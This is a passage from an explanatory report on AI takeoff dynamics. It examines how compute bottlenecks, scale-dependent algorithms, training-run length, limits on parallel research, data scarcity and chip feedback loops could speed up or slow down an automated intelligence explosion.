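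Gundlach and colleagues also compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extrapolating this trend, they estimate that the ratio was about 77 at the scale of 2017 training runs.

According to their reconstruction, by 2023 a developer at the frontier needed about 3,360 times less compute than one still using LSTMs. The switch to an early form of Transformer contributed a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7, and improvements that worked equally well at any scale contributed only 2.6. So about 88 per cent of the gain, counted in doublings, depended on scale.

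Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of these results to compare two rates of progress. At the frontier, where compute was growing, algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months. For a developer using a small, fixed amount of compute, it doubled about every 13 months, and nearly all of that slower progress came from the switch to Transformers.

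Cunningham and colleagues show why this matters for a software-only explosion by comparing two models of AI capability, C. If algorithms help equally at every scale, then

C = A × T

where A is the level of algorithms and T is training compute. If algorithms pay off only at a matching scale, then

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose A and T both start at 100, so that C is 10,000 in both models. If both double, C rises to 40,000 in both models, and an observer cannot tell which is right. If only A doubles, C rises to 20,000 in the first model but stays at 10,000 in the second. Progress under the second model would stall as soon as compute stopped growing, unless A had been lagging behind T.

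*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) goes further and assumes that investment in compute itself drives algorithmic progress. The paper notes that this assumption rules out a software-only explosion, so its forecasts are not evidence about whether one is possible, though they are useful for estimating the effects of a compute slowdown.

Scale dependence also makes good ideas hard to recognise. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a change to the Transformer that saves memory. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so the benefit was not obvious. It became important as models grew. Conversely, many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and is cited in Epoch AI's *The least understood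 driver of AI progress*. An AI workforce with a small experiment budget could therefore discard good ideas and pursue bad ones.

### Did researchers look for these algorithms because compute was growing?

Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that past progress may have depended on scale because researchers expected to have more compute and looked for algorithms that would make good use of it. A company that will soon train a model with several times as much compute has little reason to spend years perfecting methods for its current scale. If the supply of chips had stopped growing, researchers might have looked for other algorithms and found them. If so, the historical record reflects what researchers were looking for, and we can't infer from it how much progress is possible without more compute.

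Epoch AI suspects that large gains at a fixed scale are hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found them already. Josephson's small-scale tests in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) partly support this view. Three improvements that help at any scale together reduced the compute needed to train a small model by a factor of about 3.5, compared with a factor of 10 to 50 for the Transformer at large scale. However, the tests cover existing methods, found mostly by people who expected compute to grow.

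The case of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with limited access to advanced chips, is closer to a real test. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used about 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for a comparable Llama model. Josephson attributes DeepSeek's strong performance to better algorithms but notes that the most important ones work best at large scale. DeepSeek's success suggests that a shortage of chips pushes researchers towards efficiency, but it does not show that they could have found the same methods with small models, because V3 was very large.

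A software-only explosion would also start with far more compute than Gundlach and colleagues used. Forethought suggests that each increase in scale opens a new pool of useful algorithms. If compute stopped growing, automated researchers could still explore whatever people had left in the current pool. There might be little left, or there might be something as valuable as the Transformer. Evidence that algorithmic gains depend on scale lowers estimates of past progress at fixed compute, but it also makes the past a worse guide to what automated researchers would find at a much larger scale.

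The measurements are also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with fewer than 10^17 calculations and extrapolated to more than 10^22, about five orders of magnitude further. Epoch AI points out that the effect of scale might itself change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when they varied the measured difference between the two designs by 25 per cent, but this does not establish that the trend continues so far outside the tested range. They also left out improvements after a model's main training and did not run experiments on data, which Epoch AI thinks may explain much of the progress that people attribute to algorithms.

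Despite these disagreements, the forecasts are fairly close. Epoch AI expects strong compute bottlenecks, yet it gives about a 15 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold software gain within a year. Davidson gives a similar outcome a 10 to 40 per cent chance.

### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data and should run experiments. They suggest randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and measuring how much each group improves the algorithms. If a group with a tenth of the compute achieved almost as much, compute would be a weak bottleneck. They also suggest testing how often methods that succeed in small training runs still work in large ones. A test at the frontier would need as much compute as a frontier training run, so only a few organisations could do it.

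The comparisons by Gundlach and colleagues are an experiment of the second kind, but their largest model had about 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), while DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion. Assigning compute budgets at random was still a proposal in September 2026, when Cunningham and colleagues called Whitfill and Wu's results inconclusive and recommended randomly varying both labour and compute. They suggested using AI labour as a cheaper substitute for human researchers, and also surveying research managers.

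Another advantage of AI labour is that a trial could vary it widely enough to estimate ρ, which would be hard with human researchers. If α is 0.5, ten times the labour would make progress 3.0 times as fast with ρ at −0.1 and 2.8 times as fast with ρ at −0.2. Few trials could detect such a small difference, even though the maximum speed-ups are 1,024-fold and 32-fold. With a thousand times the labour, the speed-ups would be 18-fold and 10-fold, which are much easier to tell apart. AI companies are the obvious places to run this trial because they have both the AI researchers and the chips. They may already hold much of the relevant data. In Forethought's November podcast episode, *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and James Tillman discuss the case for making those data public.

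## Training time and work that must be done in sequence

More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but they do not help with steps that must be done one after another. An improved AI system cannot do research until researchers have found the improvements, tested them and built them into the system. The generation time is how long this feedback loop takes to go from one improved AI system to the next.

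In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published a toy model that shows why generation time matters. As Ord describes it, AI takes over the work of keeping Moore's law going and runs on the computers it improves. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The AI then works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + ... adds up to four years, so the model fits infinitely many doublings into that time.

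The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speed does not have to double with each generation for an infinite series of generations to take a finite time. Suppose the first generation of machines takes two years to develop the next, and the second, third and fourth generations are four, nine and 16 times as fast as the first. The four generations then take 2, 0.5, 0.22 and 0.13 years, and the whole infinite series takes about 3.3 years. If the later generations are instead only two, three and four times as fast as the first, the four take 2, 1, 0.67 and 0.5 years, and the total for the series grows without limit, although about 12,000 generations would fit into the first 20 years.

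Neither model is realistic, because Moore's law has needed more and more researchers and money, and new kinds of chips take years to bring into production. But both models reach infinity only because the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

### Why smooth equations lead to infinity

Once AI does all the research, the Jones model is a smooth equation of the form

dA/dt = k × A^p

In this model, any self-sustaining acceleration makes A reach infinity at a finite date, even if p is only slightly above 1.

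Ord shows that this partly depends on the choice of formula. If A grows at a rate of A × log(A), it accelerates forever without reaching infinity at any date. This could happen if A measured the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as their number grew. But few smooth equations behave this way, and a slight change in the returns to research would produce either exponential growth or growth that reaches infinity by a finite date.

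A more important problem is that in a smooth equation, every gain feeds back into research immediately, whereas real feedback loops move in steps. In Ord's example, a microphone is 30 metres from a loudspeaker, and the howl gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. People often do not notice steps this short, but the steps in AI research can last for months.

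The table shows how much this matters when p is 2. A starts at 1 and, under the smooth equation, reaches infinity after a year. The other columns use the same equation but update the rate of progress only at the end of each step.

| Time | Gains return at once | Gains return every month | Gains return every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| 6 months | 2 | 1.83 | 1.64 |
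| 9 months | 4 | 2.98 | 2.31 |
| 12 months | Infinite | 6.9 | 3.7 |
| 15 months | | 55 | 7.0 |
| 18 months | | 5.9 million | 19 |

With a fixed generation time, A cannot reach infinity by any date, however strong the returns, because only a finite number of steps fit in before that date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if the generation time shrinks but never falls below some positive minimum.

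### Two conditions for infinite growth

Ord then lets the generation time vary. If T₁, T₂ and so on are the lengths of successive rounds, and ΔA₁, ΔA₂ and so on are the gains in A from each round, growth is singular if and only if both of these conditions hold:

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... adds up to a finite time

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + ... grows without limit

Under the first condition, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. Under the second, the gains from those rounds eventually exceed any finite level. Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other.

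One of Ord's examples meets both conditions with very small gains. A rises by 1 in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on. The nth round takes 1/n^1.01 times as long as the first. If the first round takes a month, A has risen by 10 after nearly ten months and by 100 after 64 months, and it passes every finite level before month 101.

In his other example, round n takes 1/n units of time, and each round multiplies A by 2 to the power A. If A starts at 1 and the first round again takes a month, A goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after just over two months it is a number with 620 digits. Yet A never reaches infinity in a finite time, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit. Anyone living through the first few years would still find this second case far more explosive than the first, so knowing that A stays finite is not very reassuring.

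Doubling time can therefore fall while generation time stays the same. Suppose a company produces a new AI system every three months, and successive systems are 2, 4, 8 and 16 times as good as the ones before. Ability grows 1,024-fold in a year, and the doubling time falls from three months to about three weeks, but each generation still takes three months. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, since growth rates alone do not reveal them. Even good measurements over a few years could not prove that growth was heading for infinity, because that depends on what happens in all later generations.

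### Where the acceleration would level off

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to fall arbitrarily close to zero, because some steps will always take some minimum time. He therefore expects an explosion to go through several phases. At first, human researchers produce exponential growth. As AI takes over the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs. When the generation time can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, A approaches some ceiling and levels off.

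The machine-speed phase is exponential only if each round still improves A by the same percentage. If each round added a fixed amount, A would grow linearly. The ceiling could also be well below the limits of intelligence, since the best possible neural network might be much worse than some other kind of system.

A minimum time per round prevents infinite growth but still allows growth to speed up greatly. In the superexponential series of doublings that starts with 12, 9 and 6.75 months, A would become infinite at month 48. If each doubling is one round and a round takes at least one month, the first nine doublings are unaffected and take about 44 months. After that, A doubles once a month. By month 48 it has grown about 4,000-fold, and it keeps growing about 4,000-fold a year until something else slows it down.

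### How long a round takes now

A full round of model development takes longer than a large training run, which itself lasts three months or more. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final run comes after experiments at various scales, work on synthetic data and the training of models that nobody releases. In early 2025, Forethought put the gap between new frontier models at one to two years.

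According to Epoch AI, the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. There are economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, and Epoch AI expects the trend to reach that limit around 2027.

Companies would probably shorten their training runs if research sped up. A company that wants the best possible model by a certain date can start early and do more computing, or start late and use better algorithms. If A grows at a continuous rate g and the number of chips is fixed, the best length for the run is 1/g, which is about 11 months when A triples every year. If progress were ten times as fast, the best length would be about 33 days. Current training times do not show how short a run could be, because companies have had little reason to find out.

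Some other loops are much faster. Ord gives the example of the software that lets a model use tools, which an AI system can redesign in seconds. But a loop this fast changes only a small part of the system, and Ord expects its gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Much slower loops also exist, and developing a successor to the current method of printing the finest chips could take decades.

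Improvements made after a model's main training fall between these extremes. A company can improve the same model with further training instead of starting again. Chan and colleagues list this as a possible way around long training runs, but say nobody knows how far it can go. They found no direct evidence on how much time-consuming processes would hold back an explosion.

Generation time also limits how fast an improvement's effect can grow in Burtsev's model, in which each round multiplies that effect by at most R. If an improvement takes time τ to feed back into research, its effect can grow at a rate of at most ln(R)/τ. With R at 1.39, the effect, measured in doublings of capability, could grow at most 1.39-fold a year if each round took a year, or 3.7-fold a year if each round took three months.

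### Would retraining block an explosion?

If each new AI system needs a long training run from scratch, faster research might just mean a longer wait for the next system. Eth and Davidson argue in a paper for Forethought that companies could spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut a two-month run to about 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to improve the model. They argue that as long as each run is somewhat shorter than the last, training times could eventually approach zero, so retraining would probably delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it.

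Making each run shorter than the last is not enough to produce infinite progress in a finite time, however. Runs of 90, 60, 50 and 45 days could continue in the same pattern forever without falling below 30 days. Ord expects training times to reach a minimum like this, which would rule out infinite progress in a finite time. But an explosion that fits years of progress into months does not require training times to approach zero.

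Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates the delay from retraining in two ways. The first uses a median guess that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, a company also has to halve its training time to double the pace of the whole cycle. One more doubling of efficiency is enough, because the company can then train an equally good model with half the compute in half the time. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.

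The extra doubling matters more if the acceleration would otherwise be very fast. In the most aggressive case, the pace would double after one doubling of efficiency, and retraining raises that to two. In Chan and colleagues' 17-month example, the pace doubles after about 2.6 doublings of efficiency. Adding one more would delay the tenfold pace from month 17 to about month 23.

The second estimate uses spreadsheet models that start just after a company has trained an AI system that can do all of the company's research. At that point in the models, the company's software is already improving about ten times as fast as it did in 2025. The table gives the number of months until the equations reach infinity.

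| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run takes 100 days | Retraining, first run takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first run takes 100 days, and about twice as long if it takes 30. These delays are much longer than the first estimate of 20 per cent because, in the spreadsheets, automation arrives suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. If automation is gradual, companies would probably shorten their runs as progress speeds up, and the delay would be closer to 20 per cent. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs are already shorter when it begins, or improvements that need no retraining are large.

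Neither estimate includes a minimum training time. The spreadsheets also assume that half of the compute is used to train an existing model continuously, instead of training each new model from scratch. They could therefore underestimate the delay if companies had to start over each time.

A harsher assumption is that the generation time never shrinks. If better algorithms reach the AI researchers only once every three months, and the 17-month example is otherwise unchanged, A takes about 27 months to grow 512-fold instead of 17. With monthly updates, it takes 21 months. A can no longer reach infinity in a finite time, but its growth still accelerates. With updates every three months, A grows about fivefold in the first year and about 2,700-fold in the third, which is nearly five years' progress at the first year's pace.

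However, this calculation requires the AI researchers to improve efficiency 18-fold in a single round, the last three months of the third year, without any upgrade to themselves. They can do this in the model only because there are about 16,000 times as many of them as at the start, and the Jones formula assumes that they can all do useful work at once.

### More researchers than the work can use

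In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) challenges that assumption. Doubling the number of identical factories doubles the output of robots, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm achieve no more than one. The Jones model allows for some duplication, but it assumes that every doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce already is.

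Trammell gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times. A good enough simulator might let them test many ideas at once, but someone would first have to develop it.

The new model therefore adds a limit on how much work researchers can do side by side:

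effective research effort = min(E, P)

E is the available research effort, and P is the most effort that current tools and methods can use at once. Trammell calls these tools and methods parallelisation technology. One example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents, which lets a single project use more compute productively.

AI research would run into this limit because experiments and training runs include calculations that depend on the results of earlier ones. Extra chips let a company run more experiments at the same time, but shortening each one takes a technical advance, such as faster chips. The limit also applies because the researchers have to divide up the work, avoid repeating each other and learn from each other's results.

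AI systems might be much better at this coordination than people. A new copy can start with everything another copy knows, and copies can share code and experiment records without years of training. Trammell thinks this could produce a large one-time rise in P. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could eventually make the copies think less alike. Each copy could also become more intelligent, which would speed up research without adding researchers.

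Trammell thinks a lack of researchers and equipment has usually held progress back more than a lack of ways to combine their work. If E was always smaller than P, past data show how progress responds to more research effort, but not where extra effort would stop helping. The estimates of r are still useful, because Trammell's model also has no self-sustaining acceleration if r is below 1. If r is above 1, the outcome depends on how quickly P rises.

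Forethought gives an example in which AI researchers write papers. In the version where progress accelerates, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, while the number of AI researchers doubles. The table shows what happens if the number of researchers that can usefully work at once grows more slowly.

| Growth in the usable workforce with each doubling of efficiency | First three doublings | Outcome |
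|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months | Infinite efficiency after 8 months |
| 1.75 times | 2, 1.7 and 1.5 months | Infinite efficiency after 14 months |
| 1.5 times | 2, 2 and 2 months | Steady exponential growth |

If the usable workforce grew by less than 1.5 times, each doubling would take longer than the last. The limit on parallel work could therefore have no effect, delay an explosion or prevent it. Nobody can yet say which is most likely, or how long a delay would last, because researchers have barely studied how quickly P rises. Trammell nevertheless thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion.

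Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work. Researchers could then test how much better coordination tools raise that size. Keeping the period short would help separate the effect of crowding from that of ideas getting harder to find.

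### Ten years of progress in one

Even if acceleration stops, progress could continue at a much higher speed. Ord considers a case in which AI makes research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the growth curve. Ten years of progress would then happen every year. Progress would not accelerate further after this initial speed-up, but society would still have very little time to adapt.

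Short rounds make that pace much easier to reach. If A normally triples every year, fitting ten years of progress into one means multiplying it by about 59,000. With a round every three months, each new system would have to be about 16 times as efficient as the last. With monthly rounds it would have to be 2.5 times as efficient, and with weekly rounds only about 24 per cent more efficient. Companies that improve their models between major training runs could therefore reach a tenfold pace in much smaller steps, provided those improvements do not run out before the next large run.

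## Data, and whether gains in AI research carry over to other abilities

Large training runs usually need new training data, and so do improvements made to a model between them. Suitable data are getting harder to find. People write new text slowly, experts cannot demonstrate work that no human can do, and automatic grading works best where an answer is clearly right or wrong.

### When public text runs short

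Language models first learn by predicting text, most of it from the internet. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, said in Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* in 2024 that the amount of data online was growing by about 7 per cent a year, while the amount used for training was growing by 200 per cent. At that rate, training sets triple every year, so finding three times as much text would postpone a shortage by only a year.

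*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), the latest version of Epoch AI's projection, estimates the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projects that models will have used all of this text by some point between 2026 and 2032 (80 per cent interval). The date is around 2028 if companies choose the mix of model size and data that makes the best use of training compute. Many companies prefer to train smaller models on more text because they cost less to run, and doing this to a modest degree would bring the date forward to 2027.

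Epoch AI's 2022 version predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The date moved because researchers found that models could train better on carefully filtered web pages than on collections of books and papers, and could train on the same text several times without much loss. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 still cites the range of 2026 to 2032, according to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*.

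Running out of new text would not stop progress at once. A company can keep enlarging its models without enlarging the dataset, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would bring gains until training compute had grown by up to a hundredfold. With training compute growing four to five times a year, that would take about three years.

Models can also generate their own data. In mathematics and programming, a model proposes many solutions, a program checks them, and the correct ones become training material. Such practice can be extremely fast. Transformer gives the example of AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that for subjects where a program can't check the answers, researchers are still exploring whether they can train separate models to do it.

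### How much past progress came from data

The growth models treat algorithmic efficiency, A, as the product of research. In practice, researchers usually measure A as whatever improvement extra compute does not explain, so it includes gains from better data. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that data account for most of this measured improvement. Millidge compares two openly available models with practically identical designs, Qwen3 and the older Llama 2. Qwen3 is far more capable. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which exercise skills close to those that people test.

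Such data are expensive. Millidge puts the revenue of two data suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each. Companies pay doctors and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and they commission copies of well-known websites where AI agents can practise. Millidge admits giving no detailed evidence, and proposes an experiment that would train old and new model designs on old and new datasets with the same compute.

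*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment much like that. The experiment paired published model designs with public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, so better data helped whichever design it was paired with. Measured jointly, the newest design and dataset improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year. That is well below the usual estimate of threefold, partly because some improvements help only at larger scale.

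The experiment supports Millidge, but only for small models during their initial training on text. Large models have more room to absorb poor data, so filtering may matter less for them. Many design changes also mattered because they let companies train at larger scales without the run breaking down, and small runs cannot measure that benefit. Anson Ho argues in Epoch AI's newsletter that both data and scale-dependent algorithms were important, but thinks data better explain why models kept improving in a year when training compute grew little.

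The source of the better data matters for takeoff. If companies bought the data from human experts, then some of the progress that economists credit to research came from an outside input, which automated researchers would have to replace for progress to keep accelerating on its own. Filtering is easier to automate. Ryan Greenblatt observes that automated researchers could train models on different selections of data and compare the results. But most of the datasets in the experiment were selections from the same web crawl, and the gains from selection are limited.

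### Davidson's reply

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by Tom Davidson, accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, because AI has plenty of code to learn from but little data that demonstrates good research judgement. But once AI has taken over the research, Davidson expects a lack of data to slow an intelligence explosion, not stop it.

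He does not think the amount of data would matter much by then, because better software needs less data and researchers can reuse the same dataset in every experiment.

Data quality is a harder problem. Companies now collect examples of skill from experts and well-made software. Nobody has skills above the best human level, so to go further, AI would have to produce better examples than any it had seen. It could use scarce compute to think for a long time about each example, or to set problems whose answers are easier to check than to find.

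Davidson also describes a "paradigm tax". Current models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that explain or use it. A technique that AI invents would come with none of these, so AI might match human researchers on existing methods but fall behind them on the ones it invents. It could write the missing tutorials, but this would take compute, and models often learn less from AI-written text than from human text.

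Davidson thinks these handicaps lengthen every step by about the same proportion, so each step can still be shorter than the last. If successive doublings of efficiency would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months, making each take 50 per cent longer gives 18, 13.5 and 10.1 months. Efficiency then becomes infinite in the formula after 72 months instead of 48. Davidson would be surprised if data made an explosion take more than twice as long.

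This conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. If it grew by a third with each doubling, the three doublings would take 12 months each, with no acceleration. Good examples might well become harder to make as AI moves further from what people have done. But Davidson points out that companies already work close to the limit of human ability in many areas, so if progress there has not slowed, this added difficulty may be small.

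### Narrow and broad capability

Even an explosion that overcame these problems might improve AI at only a few kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, the skills that help AI improve algorithms, from broad capability, the skills that affect the economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into AI research. An AI system could therefore keep getting better at improving its successors while its ability to manage a building site hardly changed.

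When algorithmic progress accelerates, broad capability accelerates too only if the algorithmic gains keep carrying over strongly enough. The carry-over is the percentage by which broad capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. It can shrink, but it must shrink proportionally more slowly than the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency increases.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles twice in the first year, four times in the second and eight times in the third. The table shows how fast broad capability grows under different assumptions.

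| Gain in broad capability from each doubling of algorithmic efficiency | Growth in year 1 | Growth in year 2 | Growth in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent every year | 21 per cent | 46 per cent | 114 per cent |
| 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5 | 21 per cent | 22 per cent | 22 per cent |
| 10 per cent, then 3, then 1 | 21 per cent | 13 per cent | 8 per cent |

In the last row, an AI company's research speeds up enormously while the usefulness of its systems outside AI research grows more slowly every year. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and they expect it to include software, games and mathematics, where a computer can check the work without waiting for a person.

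In one possible scenario, a company uses AI systems to test thousands of changes to its training program each day. The same training methods make AI better at proving theorems, because a proof checker can mark every attempt. AI quickly solves long-standing mathematical problems, as well as problems in computational chemistry that a simulation can settle. A hospital that wants AI to run its wards benefits much less, because its records are private and incomplete, a decision may take months to prove right or wrong, and experimenting on patients is unacceptable. By the third year, the company's AI systems design their own successors, but the hospital still uses them mainly for paperwork.

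Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that research shares many skills with other jobs, so broad automation will probably happen alongside the automation of research. For example, most of the software engineering that AI already does is for commercial and hobby projects. This overlap is a good reason to expect some carry-over to office work, but a weaker reason to expect it in jobs whose results are hard to check.

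### How a narrow acceleration could spread

A single discovery could turn a narrow acceleration into a broad one. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of AI that is used only to raise benchmark scores but finds an algorithm that learns from very little data and keeps learning while in use. AI would then need far fewer examples to learn messy fields.

Davidson relies on a discovery of this kind. He distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both games. The Transformer was designed for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for hunting on the savannah, yet people use it to study string theory. AI companies could also test for transfer by developing a learning method on code and mathematics, then seeing how quickly it learns specialised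 accounting software or an unfamiliar video game.

If AI learned as efficiently as people do, collecting the data would not take long. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in one occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would provide over 300 years of experience. Companies might refuse to share such data, since it can set them apart from competitors. Davidson thinks they would accept deals in which the resulting AI worked only for them. He guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion.

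The disputed step is finding the learning algorithm. Humans show that learning from little data is possible, but that doesn't mean AI researchers would work out how within months. Davidson concedes that it is unclear how much less data language models need than they used to, and that models trained from scratch may never learn from as little data as people do. He expects some combination of other methods to work, such as letting a model build new concepts while it does a job.

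Even an AI that learns efficiently needs suitable data. Ord lists training data among the possible limits on an intelligence explosion, because the available data lack much of what people know from context or cannot put into words. Recordings could fill some of these gaps, but they would help less with skills such as running a company through a crisis, where each case is different and the outcome takes years. Simulated practice solves this problem only if someone can tell whether success in the simulation would carry over to the real world.

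### What a steep curve can mean

If abilities can grow at such different speeds, the choice of measure largely determines whether a chart shows an explosion. Ord gives the example of reliability. A system that gets 90 per cent of its steps right makes one mistake in every ten steps on average. At 99 per cent it makes one in 100, and at 99.9 per cent one in 1,000. The last improvement adds 900 steps to the average gap between mistakes but only 0.9 percentage points to accuracy. At 100 per cent the gap becomes infinite, although nothing extraordinary has happened.

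METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like a time between failures. Ord says that if it went to infinity, AI could do tasks like those in the test with perfect reliability, however long they were. The AI might still be bad at learning on the job or at creative work, and another system might solve much harder problems with less compute. Similarly, even if gains in algorithmic efficiency made effective compute unlimited, AI would not necessarily do good work in fields where nobody can score the results.

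The choice of scale also affects the shape of a curve. In chess's Elo rating system, each 400-point gain multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in odds. Switching between these scales can make growth look faster or slower, but it cannot turn a finite quantity into an infinite one. Switching from accuracy to time between failures can do so, because the time between failures becomes infinite when accuracy reaches 100 per cent.

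A steep rise in test results is good evidence that AI is improving fast at the tasks tested. If those tasks are part of AI research, it is also a reason to look for a stronger feedback loop. It is weak evidence about other abilities, particularly if the developer bought data designed to teach the tested skills. A better sign that progress was spreading would be a steady fall in the amount of practice AI needed to learn jobs its developers had not prepared it for.

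## Chips, factories and money as slower feedback loops

A shortage of compute limits the pace of software research only until companies can get more chips. AI could relieve the shortage by designing better chips, working with robots to build more of them, and earning the money that pays for both. Each is a feedback loop, because more compute makes AI more capable, and more capable AI is better at all three. These loops are all slower than the software loop.

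### Three loops and three explosions

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares the delays in the feedback loops. The main delay in the software loop is the roughly three months it takes to train a new frontier model.

The chip technology loop covers research at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips; TSMC, which manufactures them in Taiwan; and ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print their finest features. Better chips don't require new factories, but manufacturers may spend months fitting new equipment into existing ones and many more months producing the chips in useful quantities. Nvidia can often send a new design straight to an existing production line, while improved ASML machines must first be built and installed.

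The chip production loop increases the number of chips. It takes years because it needs new factories and, eventually, more mines, power stations and machine makers to supply them.

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, then chip research, then chip production. AI companies can collect data on their own software research, but much of the knowledge in chip research is held at other companies and passed from master to apprentice. Chip research also involves more varied tasks and physical experiments. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

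This order suggests three types of intelligence explosion. A software explosion needs only the software loop. An AI-technology explosion also needs AI to improve chips, but can use factories that people build and run. A full-stack explosion needs all three loops, including automated production. So if the software loop is too weak to sustain acceleration, that rules out only a software explosion.

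| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about three months | About 50 per cent | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Refitting factories and printing chips: many months | About 65 per cent | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Building factories: years | About 80 per cent | About 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

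The last column gives what Forethought calls very rough estimates of how far each loop could go before reaching physical limits. For software, Forethought assumes that the first AI as good as top human experts will need 100,000 times as much training compute as a human brain uses to learn. Matching the brain's efficiency would yield the first 100,000-fold gain, and going beyond it could yield another ten-million-fold gain, though that figure is mostly a guess. Chips seem likely to improve only about a hundredfold within the current technology.

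The gains multiply, so the slower loops could drive a lot of progress after software levels off. In Forethought's "gradual" scenario, neither software nor chip technology is enough, and a full-stack explosion begins at about the pace of AI progress in 2020 to 2024. In its "bumpy" scenario, software improves about a thousandfold quickly, then slows until the chip loops catch up. In its "rapid" scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens chipmaking delays so much that progress never noticeably pauses.

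### Why the slowest loop has the best odds

The software loop gets even odds because its returns to research, r, are close to the threshold of 1. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), another rough research note, cites an estimate of 1.2 with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

For chip technology, the note starts with the historical r of about 5 and adjusts it. AI would replace only the thinking that goes into hardware research, which the note assumes is 60 per cent of the inputs, so r falls to 3. Better chips let companies train more capable AI researchers as well as run more of them, which might raise r to 6. The note then lowers r to 4 because the easy improvements are running out, and a little further because experts think current chip technology is nearing its limits.

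If r were anywhere near 4, acceleration would look almost certain, so the 65 per cent presumably reflects doubts that this calculation leaves out. For example, extra compute might stop making AI much more intelligent, or extra intelligence might not help much with research.

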